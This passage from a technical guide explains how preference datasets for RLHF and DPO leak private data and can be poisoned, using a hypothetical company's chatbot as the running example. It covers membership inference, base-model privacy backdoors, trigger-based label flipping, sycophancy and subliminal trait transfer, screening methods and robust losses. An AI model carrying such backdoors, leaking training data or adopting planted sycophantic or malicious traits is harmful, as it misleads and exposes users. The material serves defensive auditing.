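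Ordinary chat logs contain more private information, depending on what one counts. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) sampled 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million chats with GPT models. An automatic detector found personal information in over 70% of the queries, even though WildChat's publishers had already run a tool to remove it. Many of the detected names come from stories and may be fictional. Almost 15% of the queries touched on a sensitive topic, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that a search for names and numbers would miss. The detector also flagged personal information in 48% of translation requests, where the answer is likely to repeat it. These rates may be higher than usual because WildChat offered free access in exchange for data, which may have attracted people with requests they would not make elsewhere.

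*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examined complete ChatGPT histories donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. At that rate, about 3,450 of Brindle's 10,000 user-rated pairs would contain personal information, assuming one message per pair.

Zaman and Garimella then removed the messages in which people described themselves and asked a language model to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. It scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, on a measure that reaches 1 when every guess is right. The model mistook half the women for men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A single preference pair reveals much less than a full history, but most of the evidence for country and gender was in the first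 5% of a user's messages. A user number links one person's messages, so keeping it in the dataset makes such guesses easier even after the names are deleted.

Passwords and access keys are rarer but can do immediate damage. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found real keys in 111 programming conversations, and users had supplied the keys in 84 of them. These came to 34 distinct keys because some people repeated the same prompt. Some of the keys in the data still worked. Users also pasted keys into their prompts for an AI agent to use in the recorded sessions of the *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), where 1,758 sessions, or 0.76%, name internal servers or similar infrastructure.

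*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a scan for personal information in the 40 million public preference pairs behind its reward model. A language model flagged 28,197 pairs, or 0.07%. Human reviewers found no real personal information in a sample of the less serious cases. A second model judged that over 93% of the 4,739 more serious cases contained only indirect details, such as an age, or invented usernames. That leaves at most about 330 pairs with direct identifiers, plus any the first scan missed.

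Most of the difference between 0.07% and 70% comes from who wrote the text and what the detector counted. Language models wrote at least part of more than 99% of the Skywork data, while people wrote the WildChat prompts. An auditor should therefore find out who wrote the text before applying a published rate to a new dataset. People's conversations can also be reused more widely than they expect. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) describes 50,496 ChatGPT conversations that people shared through a browser extension, perhaps without realising that the public could read them. The conversations became a popular dataset for fine-tuning other models.

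### What each training route exposes

Whether the plumber's phone number can come back out of Brindle's chatbot depends on where it appears in the record and how Brindle trains.

| Where the number appears | SFT on chosen answers | Reward model, then PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Not a training target if Brindle masks prompts | PPO may reuse the prompt but has no copy of it as a target | Context for both answers, not a target |
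| Chosen answer | The model learns to reproduce it | Affects only the scores | Becomes more likely relative to the rejected answer |
| Rejected answer | Not used | Affects only the scores | Becomes less likely relative to the chosen answer |

The last cell offers only partial protection. A model that has learned to avoid a text is unlikely to produce it, but someone who already has the text may be able to tell from its unusually low probability that it was in the training data.

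A company that shares its reward model can also leak private data through the model's scores. *Privacy Without Regret* argues that every score reveals a little about the preference data, and that the leakage adds up over many queries. If a service picks the highest-scoring of several answers, even a small change in the scores can change which answer users see. The scores therefore need protection too, even if the reward model never generates text.

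### Memorization in code completion

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) followed the same records through different training routes. They had Gemini Ultra, a Google model, write 6,554 short Python programs, mostly about cryptography. In 1,489 of these, they replaced a file path with one that looked personal because it contained an invented person's name. There were 100 such paths, so each appeared in about 15 programs. They used a separate set of 3,562 programs to test whether a model would reproduce ordinary code.

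The test gave the model the surrounding code and asked for the missing part. A record counted as memorized if the model's output matched the original with at most about a tenth of the text changed, and if a control model that had not trained on the records did not produce such a match. The control was needed because a good model can predict some code, such as a closing bracket, without having memorized it. The test also excluded missing parts that were very short or that the model could copy from the prompt.

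| How the model used the records | Ordinary code memorized | Personal-looking paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward-model data, then reinforcement learning, Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

IPO (identity preference optimization) is related to DPO and also trains the language model directly on preferences. Pappu and colleagues conclude that RLHF is safer than direct preference learning for sensitive data. The first column supports this conclusion. In the second column, however, models trained with IPO reproduced almost none of the paths that models trained with SFT reproduced half the time, so direct preference training does not always leak as much as SFT. The IPO runs also used different base models from the other runs, and none of the runs used DPO itself. The reinforcement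 learning algorithm was a variant of REINFORCE, which is older and simpler than PPO.

The result for reward-model data held up better. Pappu and colleagues repeated the test with larger models, another programming dataset and two datasets of ordinary text, one of them HH-RLHF, and again found very little memorization. Weakening the KL penalty, which should let the language model optimize for reward more freely, did not make it reproduce the paths either. In one such run, the model stopped writing code and answered every prompt with a single comment symbol, probably because the reward model had learned to score comments highly.

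Reinforcement learning did not reliably erase what the model had memorized during SFT. One model had memorized 319 of the ordinary programs after SFT, and between 43% and 47% of these remained memorized after reinforcement learning on other data. According to the paper's summary, memorized examples remain in the majority of cases, but these figures are just under half. For the personal-looking paths, the outcome depended heavily on the KL penalty. The model reproduced 54.8% of them both after SFT and after reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty, but 46.8% with a medium penalty and 12.6% with the weakest.

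A weak penalty also lets the model memorize more of the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Even then, the model memorized fewer than 0.5% of those prompts after 70 passes, and the rate stayed below 1% for larger models.

Pappu and colleagues suggest that companies could therefore use sensitive data to train reward models. This is reasonable only if the companies don't also use the same records for SFT.

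### PREMIA: testing whether a record was in the preference data

Memorization studies ask what a model will write. Feng and colleagues' method, PREMIA, instead tests whether a known record was in the preference data. For a single answer, it compares the answer's probability under the trained model with its probability under a reference model:

$$\rho(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

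A high ratio suggests that $y$ was a chosen answer in the training data, and a low one that it was a rejected answer. For a whole pair, the score is the difference:

$$\Delta\rho=\rho(y_c)-\rho(y_r)$$

Suppose training has made one of Brindle's chosen answers three times as probable and its rejected partner half as probable. The score is $3-0.5=2.5$. A similar pair that Brindle never used might have ratios of 1.2 and 0.9, for a score of 0.3. An attacker who sets the threshold at 1 classifies both pairs correctly. DPO trains the model to widen the gap between the logarithms of these two ratios, so the score is very close to the quantity DPO optimizes.

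Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of $\Delta\rho$, so an attacker who doesn't know the label can use a similar calculation to guess it. A positive sign alone is weak evidence of leakage, because a model may favour an answer that almost anyone would prefer. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* therefore measures only the attack's advantage over guesses from a model that has not trained on the labels.

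Feng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect DPO to leak more than PPO. They consider three sources of error: $\varepsilon_r$ from an inaccurate reward, $\varepsilon_x$ from having a limited number of prompts, and $\varepsilon_y$ from having a limited number of answers to each prompt. These errors limit how far a trained model's average reward can fall below the best achievable:

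| Where one measures the shortfall | PPO, at most | DPO, at most |
|---|---|---|
| On the training data | $2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_x$ | $2\varepsilon_r$ |
| On new data | $2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_x$ | $2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_x+2\varepsilon_y$ |

PPO avoids the last error because the model can write as many new answers as training needs, while DPO has only the two answers in each pair. DPO's limit is lower on the training data and higher on new data, the usual pattern of *overfitting*, or fitting the training records too closely. Feng and colleagues show that overfitting makes membership inference easier because training records end up with noticeably lower losses than other records. Their formula also implies that smaller datasets are at greater risk.

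The argument is suggestive but not conclusive. The table gives only upper limits, and a higher limit for DPO doesn't prove that its error is larger. The derivation also leaves out the KL penalty, which restrains the changes in probability that PREMIA measures. To show directly that DPO leaks at least as much as PPO, Feng and colleagues assume that both methods find the best possible solution and that one fixed loss threshold separates members from non-members. Their more general result drops the fixed threshold but assumes that the losses on different records are independent. It also assumes that the model overfits given the rest of the training data, a condition they added in a later revision.

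The experiments are stronger evidence. Feng and colleagues trained models on two datasets: questions from Stack Exchange, where votes decided the preferred answer, and film reviews from IMDB, where the more positive text won. They report the *AUROC*, the probability that a random training record gets a higher score than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. These are the results for whole pairs:

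| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.899 | 0.515 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.928 | 0.519 | 0.692 | 0.519 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 0.934 | 0.516 | 0.509 | 0.517 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0.907 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.932 | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.513 |

Test results for PPO stayed close to chance throughout. DPO leaked badly on Stack Exchange, but on IMDB the pair test did little better than guessing for the larger models. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the ease of the IMDB task. Mistral 7B could identify the preferred review over 90% of the time after a fifth of one pass through the data, so the task required little memorization of individual records. Developers therefore have to estimate DPO's leakage risk using data like their own.

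On Stack Exchange, testing the whole pair also worked better than testing one answer. For Mistral 7B, the AUROC was 0.93 for pairs, compared with 0.80 for chosen answers and 0.76 for rejected ones. The attacker needs the exact text and its probability under both models. Those probabilities are easy to get with downloadable weights and harder to get from a chat service that returns only words. The reference doesn't have to be the right base model. When the researchers used OpenLLaMA 7B as the reference for the 3B model and vice versa, the AUROC for pairs was still 0.86 to 0.88.

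### Later results, and DPO compared with SFT

A small replication supports the DPO result. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, trained Gemma 2 2B with DPO on a pool of 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and used a version of PREMIA that adjusts for answer length. The average AUROC over three runs was 0.80. This estimate is rough because each test compared at most 100 pairs used in training with an equal number of unused pairs.

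They then added pairs whose rejected answers revealed invented private identifiers. The AUROC fell to about 0.6, though not for every kind of pair. The model also became much less likely to complete the identifiers, but this is weak evidence about real secrets, because training had explicitly taught the model to avoid those identifiers, whereas a customer's phone number may well be in the chosen answer.

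It is less clear whether DPO leaks more than SFT. In Feng and colleagues' test of Mistral 7B on Stack Exchange, the AUROC for pairs was 0.55 for the SFT model and 0.93 for the DPO model. That comparison is fair only if the SFT model was trained on the same records. SFT also doesn't use rejected answers, so it doesn't train the model to separate them from chosen ones. Pappu and colleagues found similar rates for SFT and IPO on ordinary code, but they used different base models. A proper comparison would use both methods to train the same base model on the same chosen answers.

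SFT is not safe from membership inference. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, developed a test that uses the places where a fine-tuned model predicts the wrong word but still gives the right one more probability than expected. The test identified 14.0% of training records while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other records, compared with 1.8% for earlier methods. With 1,000 training records and 1,000 others, that would mean 140 correct identifications and one false one. An AUROC can hide this risk because it averages over all thresholds, including those that produce many false alarms.

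Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) also challenge the reassuring results for reinforcement learning in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They had open models generate text without giving them a question, then looked for the closest match in the published training data. They compared meaning, whereas earlier work mostly compared strings of characters, and they estimate that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of the training data a model reveals. OLMo 2 13B produced many close matches to its SFT data. Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, trained with PPO, repeated some of its training questions word for word. The probability of some training questions rose from about $10^{-11}$ before PPO to $10^{-5}$ after.

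This does not overturn the finding about reward-model data, because the repeated text came from prompts that PPO used directly, and Barbero and colleagues did not test preference pairs. But it shows that a prompt can appear in a model's output even though PPO never trains the model to write it. A match in meaning also does not always reveal a secret. A phone number with different digits reveals nothing, whereas a maths question with different numbers still reveals the developer's exercise.

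Training on checkable rewards leaves less evidence of which examples a model has seen than SFT does. In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), researchers mixed 64 test problems into 640 training prompts for Qwen2-7B. Membership inference improved far less than after SFT on the same kind of data, because the reward doesn't depend on matching a reference solution. The model's behaviour still changed. It solved 17.0% of the problems it had trained on and 8.8% of similar ones it had not, although with so few problems the true gap could be close to zero. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise found that a model's responses to a prompt are a better sign of exposure than how well it fits a fixed answer.

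### When the base model is built to leak

These measurements assume that nobody tampered with the model before fine-tuning. A dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor designed to reveal the data later used to fine-tune the model.

Shanglun Feng and Florian Tramèr showed in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) that an attacker who alters a pretrained model and later obtains the fine-tuned weights can reconstruct individual training examples. They also found that tampering makes attacks much stronger against models trained with differential privacy, which mathematically limits the influence of any one record. A loose limit that seems adequate for an untampered base model may therefore be too weak for one from an untrusted source.

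*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no access to the fine-tuned weights. The attacker publishes a base model containing a backdoor, then queries the model after someone else has fine-tuned it. In tests on four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning prompts word for word under conditions the researchers consider practical, and up to 94.9% under more favourable ones. The researchers also tried to detect the backdoor, but an improved version of the attack evaded their check.

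Both studies used ordinary fine-tuning rather than preference pairs, so the rates for DPO or a reward model could be quite different. The studies still change one entry in Brindle's table, which lists the supplier of the base model as able to read only the public file because Brindle runs the model itself. Once the chatbot is open to the public, the supplier can query it like anyone else, and Brindle should assume that these queries may reveal its private fine-tuning prompts.

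## Screening the dataset before training

Brindle can check its 100,000 pairs before training on them. The quickest checks compare files and take minutes, while the most demanding require training a trial model and working out which records changed its behaviour. It makes sense to start with the quick checks because they may rule out a whole file before anyone examines its records.

### Origin and file integrity

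A *cryptographic hash* is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one label produces a different hash. If the hash of Brindle's copy matches the one the publisher posted, the two files are the same. In a *signed release*, the publisher also signs the file with a private key, so an intruder who replaces both the file and the posted hash can't produce a valid signature. These checks reveal practically any later change, but not poison already in the file when the publisher signed it. The labelling company could make some of that earlier tampering detectable by hashing each annotator's batch as soon as it is finished.

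Many public datasets repackage older ones. If the download includes pairs from HH-RLHF, Brindle can compare them with the same pairs in Anthropic's release and list every one whose label differs. This finds all the flipped labels among the matching pairs, along with any legitimate corrections. It can't check new pairs, and Fu and colleagues point out that a model's owner usually lacks the full history of its preference data.

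### Personal details and credentials

Pattern matching finds text with a fixed form, such as email addresses, card numbers and the many access keys that begin with a known prefix. Names and medical details have no fixed form, so finding them takes a language model and people to check the doubtful cases. Some private information will still get through, as Yu and colleagues found with the Chatbot Arena conversations. If 3,450 of Brindle's user-rated pairs contain such information and its tool cleans 95% of them, about 170 will still contain it.

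The tool also needs to redact both answers in a preference pair consistently. If it replaces the plumber's phone number with a placeholder in the chosen answer but misses it in the rejected one, where the digits have spaces between them, DPO trains the model to prefer placeholders to phone numbers. The tool should process the prompt and both answers together, and Brindle should drop any pair in which the replacements don't match.

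Deleting worker and user ID numbers protects people's privacy but prevents an auditor from grouping suspicious pairs by the person who supplied them. Brindle can keep the numbers in a separate file with restricted access and leave them out of the training data.

### Duplicates and rare strings

Hashing each record finds exact duplicates, and comparing short runs of words finds near-duplicates. Duplicates make a model more likely to memorize a record and give whoever supplied it more influence over training. If two copies of a pair have opposite labels, either the annotators disagreed or somebody flipped a label.

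Comparing word frequencies in a suspect dataset with those in a reference dataset can expose a rare trigger. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), this check caught every record containing the made-up trigger "BadMagick" and flagged no clean ones. When the poison was subtler, neither this check nor a language model acting as judge caught more than 6% of the poisoned records, even with full knowledge of the attack.

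A search for rare words would also miss the ordinary question that Fu and colleagues used as a trigger. But about 4,900 of their prompts ended with that question, so a list of the most common final sentences would probably have revealed it. If the trigger is a topic, neither method helps much, because clean prompts on the same topic use the same words.

### Why the text gives little away

Searching a safety dataset for harmful content doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with it, because such datasets contain harmful prompts by design and often harmful chosen answers too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to keep only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. Only 16% of 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF passed, and 8% of 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82% of the chosen answers were unsafe, because the label marks only which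 of the two answers is safer. In HH-RLHF, 87% of the rejected answers were safe, because "rejected" often means less helpful.

A flipped pair contains only ordinary text. If an attacker swaps the labels on two answers about opening a socket, the prompt and answers stay the same and only the ranking is wrong. Honest annotators often rank answers wrongly too. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports that noise in preference labels often exceeds 20%. At that rate, Brindle would have about 20,000 doubtful labels, and 500 poisoned ones would be hard to notice among them.

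### Checking the annotators

If several people label the same pairs, Brindle can measure how often each agrees with the others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a way to estimate each annotator's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. The method starts with a guess at the true preference for each pair and uses it to estimate how often each annotator confuses the three possible labels (one answer, the other, or a tie). It then uses these error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps.

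Checking how often each annotator agrees with the majority exposes one who is careless or reverses most labels, but not one who flips only a few. Suppose honest annotators agree with the majority 75% of the time, and another annotator flips 50 of 1,000 labels but labels the rest honestly. That annotator's agreement falls to 25% on those 50 but only to 72.5% overall. If Brindle has second opinions on 100 of the 1,000 pairs, chance alone typically moves the overall figure by about four points, more than the 2.5-point drop.

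Removing the least consistent annotators also changes the values the data reflects. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found that this reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Such filtering can still improve training. *Users as Annotators* (2025) simulated users who paid varying amounts of attention, and keeping only the 80% who seemed most attentive raised the average reward of the DPO-trained model by more than 10%. But these simulated users were only inattentive, and an attacker who labels most pairs carefully could pass the same filter.

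Hidden test questions, or *golden questions*, are pairs with a known answer mixed into an annotator's normal work. For Brindle, the wrong answer in a pair might tell the customer to work on a live socket. An annotator who reverses every label would fail at once, but one who reverses a random twentieth of them would still pass 20 questions in a row 36% of the time, since $0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$. An annotator who reverses labels only on prompts containing "marigold" would pass every question that doesn't contain that word. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* notes that preference tasks often have no agreed right answer, which limits how many good test questions a company can write.

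### Comparing labels with a trusted reward model

Brindle can also score both answers in each pair with a reward model that comes from a source it trusts and was not trained on the suspect data, then flag the pairs where the label contradicts the scores. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward models matched workers' labels about 75% of the time, so a similar model would flag about 25% of honest labels and 75% of flipped ones. If 500 of 100,000 labels were flipped, it would flag 375 flipped labels and 24,875 honest ones, so only 1.5% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned.

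Published results for more selective thresholds are poor. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested several detectors on poisoned preference pairs for image generation:

| What the detector used | Poison caught at 1% false alarms | Poison caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two reward scores | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Reward score of the chosen image | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Distance of the chosen image from typical ones | 6.4% | 23.8% |

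The score gap did no better than random selection. The attackers designed the poisoned images themselves, so these rates may not apply to flipped text pairs.

Screening out records that are hard for a model to learn, as measured by high loss, may not work either. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), poisoning 1% of 10,000 fine-tuning records taught Llama-7B unwanted refusals. Discarding the half of the records with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned ones, about as many as discarding half at random. The researchers found that the model learned to refuse more easily than it learned to write an answer.

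### From flagged pairs to poisoned pairs

Suppose Brindle had a much better detector that caught 90% of poisoned pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. If 500 of 100,000 pairs were poisoned, it would catch 450 of them and also flag 995 of the 99,500 clean pairs. Of the 1,445 flagged pairs, 31% would be poisoned, because poisoned pairs are so rare that even a 1% error rate on clean pairs produces more false alarms than correct detections.

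Deleting all 1,445 pairs would remove only 1% of Brindle's clean data. The 50 poisoned pairs that remain are a larger problem, because 50 triggered pairs were enough to reverse the preference in the earlier example with regularization.

Grouping the flagged pairs by who supplied them can solve this problem. The table compares the number of flags in a group with the number expected if every pair in it were clean.

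| Where the 500 poisoned pairs are | Size of the group | Flags expected if clean | Flags found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from one annotator | 1,000 | 10 | 455 |
| 25 from each of 20 annotators | 1,000 per annotator | 10 | 32 |
| All in the public dataset | 70,000 | 700 | 1,145 |
| Spread evenly over all the data | Any 1,000 pairs | 10 | 14 |

In the first case, Brindle can discard that annotator's entire batch. This removes all 500 poisoned pairs, including the 50 that the detector missed, along with 500 clean ones. With 20 dishonest annotators, each still stands out. If the poison is in the public dataset, the excess is too large to be due to chance, but discarding the dataset would remove 70% of the training data. If the poison is spread evenly, Brindle learns almost nothing from grouping.

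Grouping flags by annotator also makes a weak detector useful. A detector that catches 6.4% of poisoned pairs with a 1% false-alarm rate would find 32 of the 500, and about 97% of its flags would be false. But if one annotator supplied all the poisoned pairs, that annotator would have 37 flags instead of the expected 10. An auditor should first check whether the annotator had unusually difficult tasks, since false alarms are more common on some subjects than others.

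The same approach can reveal a trigger that nobody suspected. For each word in the prompts, Brindle can count how often the trusted reward model contradicts the label. If all 500 flipped pairs contain "marigold" and no honest prompt does, the model would contradict about 375 of those labels, compared with about 125 for 500 honest pairs. With so many words in the data, some will stand out by chance, so Brindle should require a larger excess of contradictions for words that appear in only a few prompts.

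### Data attribution

*Data attribution* estimates which training records caused a particular behaviour. One approach uses *influence functions*, which estimate how a model would change if a record counted for slightly more in training. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models with the formula

$$I(d)=-\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(d)$$

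Here $\ell(d)$ is the loss on training pair $d$, $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on a small set of trusted pairs, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive $I(d)$ means that giving $d$ more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted pairs.

In the clean version of Brindle's socket example, suppose the trusted pairs all favour the harmless answer. A pair labelled in favour of the harmful answer then has a positive influence score. This score is three times as large as the negative score of a correctly labelled pair, because the mislabelled pair gets three times the weight in training. But an honest worker's mistake gets the same score as a label flipped by an attacker.

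A backdoor is harder to find. In the "marigold" example, the poisoned pairs change nothing on prompts without the trigger, so if no trusted pair contains the trigger, each poisoned pair has an influence of zero. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could then examine every score without finding the poisoned pairs.

Min and colleagues tested whether influence scores can detect biases that need no trigger. In 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, they flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers or, in a separate test, 4.2% to favour flattering or overly agreeable ones. The scores separated flipped from unflipped pairs with an AUROC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods. Fifty trusted pairs were enough, but the AUROC fell to 0.62 when the trusted pairs came from another dataset.

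The method also found errors in the original HH-RLHF labels. People judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 pairs chosen at random. The computation would take about 11 hours for a dataset the size of Brindle's. Influence functions do better when each record has one right answer. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, found nearly 90% of the wrong labels they had planted in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

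An approach that needs less compute compares the internal activity that different answers produce in one model. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied OLMo 2 7B, which had learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests if they also contained a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Nobody had planted this behaviour. The researchers ran the new, compliant answers and the old refusals through the pre-DPO model and averaged the difference in internal activity. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference in activity between the chosen and rejected answers matched this average.

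Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels instead reduced it by 78%. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing the pairs from the four worst reduced the behaviour by 84%. Ranking the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model judge. But the developer first has to train a trial model and notice what it does wrong, which is difficult if the behaviour appears only with an unknown trigger.

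Rosser and Lee had much less success with SFT data in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. For nearly all seven, discarding the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible did no better than discarding 10% at random. The main exception was refusing harmful requests. Training on programming problems alone also produced the other six behaviours, some more weakly, but did not increase refusals. Rosser and Lee therefore suspect that SFT mostly brings out an assistant character that the model already has.

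Their methods did work when they knew which records were bad. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misaligned on other topics too, with 6,000 ordinary ones. Each method then removed half of the data. Before removal, 18.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

| How they ranked the records | Bad records removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
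| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC, a form of influence function | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in internal activity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The judge wrongly removed 2.7% of the ordinary examples. At the same error rates, it would find about 487 of Brindle's 500 poisoned pairs but also flag about 2,700 clean ones. It would probably do worse on flipped pairs, since they don't contain obviously bad advice.

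If harmful text is the concern, another option is to keep only the safest records. *Concept Influence* reports that a model trained on the safest-looking 5% of a human-written fine-tuning dataset was as capable as one trained on all of it and gave less harmful answers. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) discard the pairs whose reversal would affect training most, without trying to identify which labels were flipped.

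### Behaviour that no single record explains

A model can learn a bad behavior from preference data that contains no bad records to screen out. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B abandoned correct answers when the user objected 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Of about 260,000 training pairs, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a false objection.

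Removing up to 60,000 pairs with Goodfire's method barely helped. Blank and colleagues estimate that a developer could discard over 70% of the pairs at random without reducing the behaviour. The behaviour came from the choice of models that wrote the answers. In much of the data, a large model had written every chosen answer and a small one every rejected answer, and the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced the behaviour at a rate of 35%, and swapping their labels reduced it to 0.6%. Checking which models wrote the answers would have revealed more than reading the answers.

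Cloud and colleagues demonstrated a more extreme case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). A teacher model told to love cats continued lists of numbers, and a filter removed everything except the numbers. A student model trained on these lists then named cats as its favourite animal more often. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers with a favourite colour often made their students prefer related colours.

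It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect appeared with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 50.4% of the time with the same system prompt as in training and 12.9% without one.

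In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) could recover a teacher model's preference from the number lists even when the student model hadn't picked it up. Two Llama 3 models that barely changed under the usual training method did change when they trained only the part that represents individual words. Finding nothing in a trial run therefore doesn't show that the data is safe for a different kind of training.

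From 740,000 real preference pairs in the public Tulu 2.5 dataset, researchers selected 25,000 that would make a model flatter its users and another 25,000 that would make it malicious. Earlier work had found that pairs selected this way look unrelated to the behaviour they produce. DPO on these pairs strengthened the intended trait, even in models unrelated to the one used for the selection. Because every record is genuine, comparing individual records with the original release would reveal nothing wrong. A buyer of a "curated" subset should therefore ask how the supplier chose it and compare it with a random subset of the same size.

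To detect such traits, Hu and colleagues developed SALVE, which searches for a written instruction that would make a model behave as if it had been trained on the dataset. It first finds a string of numbers that has this effect when used in place of the system prompt. It then prompts the model to put those numbers into words, and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. On number lists from teacher models that favored a particular animal, SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard prompt-search methods never did.

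SALVE also works with the DPO loss. For almost every model tested on the selected Tulu pairs, at least one of three runs produced an instruction that revealed the hidden trait, while random pairs almost always produced generic instructions. But Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to carry a trait, and they warn that one instruction may capture only the strongest effect in the data. SALVE could therefore easily miss a backdoor in 500 of Brindle's 100,000 pairs.

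## Training so that no single record matters much

Screening will miss some records. In the earlier examples, Brindle's detector left 50 poisoned pairs in the dataset, and its redaction tool left personal information in about 170. Brindle can choose a training method that limits how much those records change the model. Some methods adjust the DPO loss to allow for wrong labels, while differential privacy limits the influence of every record, regardless of its content. Both approaches usually reduce model quality somewhat, and both protect much less against a large group of coordinated records.

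### DPO losses built for wrong labels

A variant called rDPO assumes that each label has the same known chance $q$ of being wrong. It replaces the loss on each pair with

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}(z)=\frac{(1-q)\,\ell(z)-q\,\ell(-z)}{1-2q}$$

Here $z$ is the chosen answer's DPO score minus the rejected answer's, and $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$ is the ordinary loss. The subtracted term is the loss the pair would have with the opposite label. If errors are random, their effects cancel on average and the model learns as if every label were correct.

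The correction strengthens the backdoor when the false labels all fall on one trigger. In the "marigold" example, 5% of the triggered labels favour the harmless answer, and ordinary training produces a gap of −2.94. If Brindle assumes that 2% of labels are wrong, rDPO treats some of those honest labels as mistakes and adjusts their share to $(0.05-0.02)/(1-0.04)$, or 3.1%, which widens the gap to −3.43. If Brindle assumes an error rate of 5% or more, the loss on these pairs has no minimum, so the gap keeps widening for as long as training runs.

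Another variant, DR-DPO, gives less weight to pairs that the model predicts badly, since many of them may be mislabelled. But a model that has started to learn a backdoor predicts the poisoned pairs well, so DR-DPO gives less weight to the correctly labelled pairs that contradict them.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang and colleagues present Trim-K, a method based on the constant gradient shift that each flip causes in a model with fixed features. The size of that shift is $\beta$ times the distance between the two answers' features. It is the same whichever answer is labeled "chosen", so an attacker can't hide a pair by flipping it. Trim-K ranks all pairs by the size of this shift and discards the top $K$, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the developer wants to guard against. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less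 weight.

For any attack with at most $K$ flips, they prove that

$$\lVert\nabla\tilde F-\nabla F\rVert\;\le\;B+\frac{K\,s_{K+1}}{N-K}$$

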